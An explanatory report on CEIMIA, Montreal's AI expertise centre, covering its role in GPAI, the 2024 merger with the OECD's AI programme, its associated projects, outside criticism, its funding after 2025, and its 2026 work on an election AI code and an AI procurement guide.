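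There is little sign that the domestic task took up much of CEIMIA's time in 2020. The announcements include no deadline for it and no request for a report. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021* (2021) still described the federal C$10 million as support for the activities of CEIMIA and GPAI, with no separate amount for work on commercialisation. The RAI Institute's later summary of the centre's objectives mentioned supporting GPAI's experts and developing skills in responsible AI, but not commercialisation.

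## How has CEIMIA's role changed since GPAI joined with the OECD?

Until mid-2024, CEIMIA's main work for GPAI was supporting the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. GPAI then combined with the OECD's programme on AI, and both working groups became part of a larger network of experts. CEIMIA now focuses more on applied projects alongside the centres in Paris and Tokyo. It also works on AI in Quebec, outside GPAI.

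### The 2021 plan and its results

CEIMIA adopted its first strategic plan in 2021 and was still following it in 2024. CEIMIA's *Rapport d’activités*, which covers the year to 31 March 2025, lists five objectives:

- carry out innovative, high-impact and socially responsible applied projects
- promote Quebec's and Canada's expertise in responsible AI
- develop new models of collaboration and funding
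- help include low- and middle-income countries
- publicise CEIMIA's work and strengthen its reputation

Only the first is close to what GPAI's founding members had asked for, which was support for the working groups' practical projects. Two of the others concern the reputations of Canada and CEIMIA, in line with Quebec's hope of gaining influence through the centre. By CEIMIA's count, 86% of its projects in 2024–25 had a Quebec or Canadian partner, and 14 Canadians, seven of them from Quebec, have been GPAI experts.

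CEIMIA also counts 87 project outputs since 2021, including 35 in 2024–25, and says more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted its results. The counts show that its pace was increasing, but they are a poor measure of quality because a policy guide and a working database each count as one output. Executive director Sophie Fallaha calls the 35 outputs "practical tools" in her introduction, while the chapter on projects calls them results. "Tested or adopted" could mean anything from a single trial to permanent use.

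The evidence of use is better for Weave, an open platform for electricity data that CEIMIA developed with the Centre for AI and Climate. The British government contributed more than £1.2 million. According to CEIMIA, Weave holds over two billion rows of smart-meter data from more than two million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it. These are also CEIMIA's own figures, but the download figure measures use.

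### Why GPAI joined the OECD

The immediate reason GPAI joined with the OECD was that its members could not agree on new terms for the OECD to host its secretariat, according to a GPAI concept note. The existing agreement was due to end in December 2023. The members extended it by six months and asked a small working group for a long-term plan. The group proposed either keeping GPAI's structure but moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or forming a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name. The executive council chose the joint partnership in March 2024.

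The note argued that a single secretariat would avoid overlap and reduce costs. GPAI's members had each been contributing €54,000 to the secretariat. Under the new plan, countries that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget would pay a proposed €20,000 a year. In public, the OECD (2024) emphasised other benefits, such as closer links between AI policy and research and a combined pool of experts.

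The integrated partnership took effect on 1 July 2024, and ministers announced it in New Delhi two days later. It began with 44 members, all on an equal footing whether or not they belonged to the OECD. In their declaration, the ministers promised the centres an "active role" and said they would merge GPAI's expert group with the OECD's network of AI experts (GPAI, 2024).

The merger ended the original division of labour. GPAI had four working groups and the OECD had six, covering subjects such as AI incidents, risk and accountability, and data and privacy. The secretariat was to look for gaps and duplication among all ten. CEIMIA now describes its support for the Responsible AI and Data Governance groups in the past tense, and says it has since focused more on applied projects that extend their work.

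The centres formally gained a role in planning. Each has a seat on the steering group, which prepares proposals, and observer status in the plenary, the members' main decision-making body, but no vote in either. The OECD secretariat took over coordinating the experts, which had been the centres' job. The centres' place in the new structure seems to have needed some negotiation, since the executive council approved the plan on 4 June only on condition that it clarify their role.

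### Consensus work and associated projects

The partnership separates the work its members approve together from the projects the centres run. The concept note proposed a distinct brand for the centres' projects, and that brand became "GPAI Associated Project".

| | GPAI work programme | GPAI Associated Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the work | The OECD secretariat, in consultation with experts | The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, with experts and partners |
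| Members' control | The plenary approves each report by consensus | Members have three weeks to comment on a proposal and its use of the brand |
| Money | The OECD's core budget, fees from other members and voluntary contributions | National funding for the centres and outside support for projects, with nothing from the partnership's budget |
| Usual results | Policy analysis, reports and guidance | Tools, pilots, mentoring and training |

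The centres have more freedom under this arrangement than before. GPAI's 2022 rules let a single member block a centre's plan for a funded collaboration, whereas the concept note mentions only comments on associated projects, with no veto. However, while a government can use the results of an associated project, nobody can present them as the position of 44 members unless the plenary approves them.

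The Tokyo centre belongs to NICT, Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and works mainly on generative AI. CEIMIA, Inria and NICT signed a three-way agreement after a workshop in Paris in May 2024. They call their joint operation a network operations centre, but each still has separate funding.

OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes the three centres' projects as a four-part cycle. At an annual innovation workshop, experts and officials choose problems and sketch projects to address them. The "lab" carries out exploratory research. The "incubator" develops and pilots promising ideas with governments and sponsors, and the "academy" turns the results into courses and other teaching materials.

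The workshop is CEIMIA's contribution to the cycle. CEIMIA held the first one in Montreal, with nearly 110 participants, and later workshops in Paris and Tokyo used the same format. In Paris, about 120 people from 24 countries spent 12 hours on subjects such as AI safety and sustainable agriculture, and proposed ten project ideas. The Tokyo workshop in May 2025 drew 140 people from 36 countries and led to two new projects for 2026, one on multilingual AI and one on an online collection of good practices. The 2026 work plan has nine associated projects.

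### What survives of the original assignment

Two of the nine projects continue the subjects that GPAI gave Montreal in 2020. One, the government data-sharing roadmap, covers data governance. In the first phase, the team examined what data governments hold and why they struggle to provide it for AI. The obstacles included legal uncertainty, fragmented technical systems and data isolated in separate departments. In the second phase, the team wrote a step-by-step guide for public bodies, which covers the process from the initial assessment to the rules for managing the data and includes checklists and templates for case studies.

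Three governments tried the roadmap: the state of Jigawa in Nigeria, Türkiye's Digital Transformation Office and AGESIC, Uruguay's agency for electronic government. CEIMIA says the pilots led to improvements and showed that the roadmap could be adapted to different settings. The pilots are reasonable evidence that officials can use the roadmap, but CEIMIA does not report whether any of the three later shared more data or whether anyone built a better AI system as a result. The plan for 2026 was to offer workshops to GPAI's members.

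The mentoring programme, Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, continues the work on responsible AI. GPAI launched it in 2023 to help teams building AI systems put principles such as fairness and transparency into practice as they grow. In 2024, CEIMIA and Canada's International Development Research Centre extended it to West Africa.

Forty African mentors took a training course before advising teams. The ten-hour course had four modules, which covered the programme's tools, AI governance in Africa, methods for assessing responsible AI, and gender equality. About 20 of these mentors now lead the African initiative with the Canadian research centre and the African Centre for Technology Studies, while CEIMIA provides technical support. This is a good sign because local people have taken over much of the work.

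The effect on the AI systems is less clear. CEIMIA says the teams learned to reduce bias, protect sensitive information and consider ethical questions in their decisions, but it says less about whether their products changed. The programme opened applications for a third global group of teams and mentors in 2025, and the OECD expected it to continue through 2026.

Both projects are more practical than the consultants' studies that CEIMIA supported in 2020. The roadmap, which has two of its three pilots in Nigeria and Uruguay, also partly responds to the call in one of those studies for stronger data capabilities in the Global South.

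### Criticism of GPAI and its centres

The most detailed outside criticism came two months after the merger, in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), which says that GPAI had struggled with its structure, budget and mission. The article considers GPAI's growth from 15 members to 29 its clearest success, and predicts that the merger will solve the three problems. CEIMIA does not address the article in its activity report, but some of the report's figures and GPAI's rules are relevant to the argument.

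Brookings criticises GPAI's structure on the grounds that the Montreal and Paris centres oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control and had little sense of ownership themselves. "Oversaw" overstates the centres' limited formal powers. But the centres had the staff and could hire the contractors, and both were in the founding countries, so a member without a centre might understandably have felt like an outsider. The Tokyo centre brought the number of host countries to three, and the concept note included no plans for others for the time being.

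Brookings says it was nearly impossible for foreign governments to give money to the Canadian and French centres, and that GPAI had led members to expect contributions to be small, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty about funding caused frequent staff turnover.

CEIMIA's accounts of its projects suggest that "nearly impossible" is an exaggeration. It reports C$5.7 million from the United Kingdom for work on data justice, data trusts and Weave, and C$1.5 million from Singapore for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies. Together these make up more than half of the C$12.1 million total that CEIMIA gives for all the initiatives it takes part in. Still, the money came mostly from two governments and was for particular projects, so the concern about stable budgets remains. The merger did not resolve it either, because each centre still depends on its own country.

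The disagreement over GPAI's mission affected the centres less directly. According to Brookings, many experts thought they had joined to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted them to produce practical tools and leave policy to governments. The experts became frustrated, and GPAI produced too little of use. A count of 87 outputs does not refute that complaint, which was about usefulness. The new arrangement at least separates the two kinds of work explicitly, with policy going through the plenary and practical work going to the centres.

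### Funding after the first five years

Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions extended the founding agreement, which ran out on 30 September 2025. It is unclear whether Ottawa has since signed a new one or whether Quebec has replaced its original grant.

CEIMIA appears to still receive funding, but the available sources don't give amounts. Quebec's economy ministry says in *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle* that the province supports CEIMIA as part of its role in GPAI. The OECD says all three centres benefit from national funding. CEIMIA was still publishing in November 2026, more than a year after the federal agreement ended, so it still had some source of funding.

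CEIMIA had been preparing for a less certain future, naming resilience as its priority in its 2025–26 plans and saying it would diversify its revenue. It already had some private funding. Google's *New research grants to bolster Canada’s AI ecosystem* announced $2.7 million from the company's philanthropic arm for CEIMIA and two other Canadian organisations, though how they divided the money is unclear.

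In June 2026, the federal government published a new national strategy, AI for All. CEIMIA (2026) welcomed it the same day and offered to help put it into practice, particularly by improving public knowledge of AI and trust in it. CEIMIA did not mention any funding for itself in the statement. Its federal grant had recently run out, which may have been one reason for the offer, but the strategy also fits the work it was already doing.

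### From Brazil to Quebec in 2026

CEIMIA's main GPAI event that year was the fourth innovation workshop, held in Brazil on 19 and 20 May. CEIMIA led the organising at the invitation of Brazil's science ministry, working with the Paris and Tokyo centres. According to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), 75 experts and government representatives from more than fifteen countries attended, about half as many as in Tokyo a year earlier. They worked on AI literacy, international cooperation, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity in AI models. The workshop is part of GPAI because it shapes the plan for the associated projects, but it is not part of the consensus work that the OECD coordinates.

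CEIMIA said these topics reflected Canadian priorities, and that it planned to align its future work with the coming federal strategy and help consolidate Canada's leadership in responsible AI. In the same release, it called itself a "neutral broker". These two roles can coexist, especially when other countries share Canada's priorities, but they can also conflict, as CEIMIA's international and domestic tasks did in 2020.

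CEIMIA's two best-documented projects from the second half of the year appear to fall outside GPAI. Both were for Quebec, and neither is among the associated projects that the OECD describes in the 2026 plan. CEIMIA's partner in both was IVADO, an AI research and training consortium led by the Université de Montréal. The two organizations had already published work together on AI and democracy.

On 24 August, six weeks before Quebec's general election, four parties in the National Assembly endorsed a code of conduct on AI in politics that IVADO and CEIMIA had developed. The Coalition avenir Québec, the Quebec Liberal Party, the Parti Québécois and Québec solidaire promised to be transparent about their use of AI and to avoid content likely to mislead voters, according to IVADO (2026). The two organisations also offered training to the parties' staff.

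The parties described their commitment differently. The Coalition's director said the party would not use AI in the campaign at all, and Québec solidaire's spokesperson said every party had agreed not to use it for electoral purposes. The Liberal leader spoke of embracing AI's opportunities while using it responsibly in politics, which is closer to the code's stated principles.

In November, CEIMIA, IVADO and Future Earth Canada published a guide to the environmental effects of buying AI systems, written mainly for purchasing staff in public bodies. The guide describes 48 practices in six stages, from deciding whether the organisation needs AI to measuring and disclosing the system's performance (IVADO, 2026). It recommends starting with steps that take little effort and have a large effect. CIRAIG, a research centre attached to two Montreal universities, researched and wrote the guide, and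 the Quebec government gave advice and took part in the expert committee.
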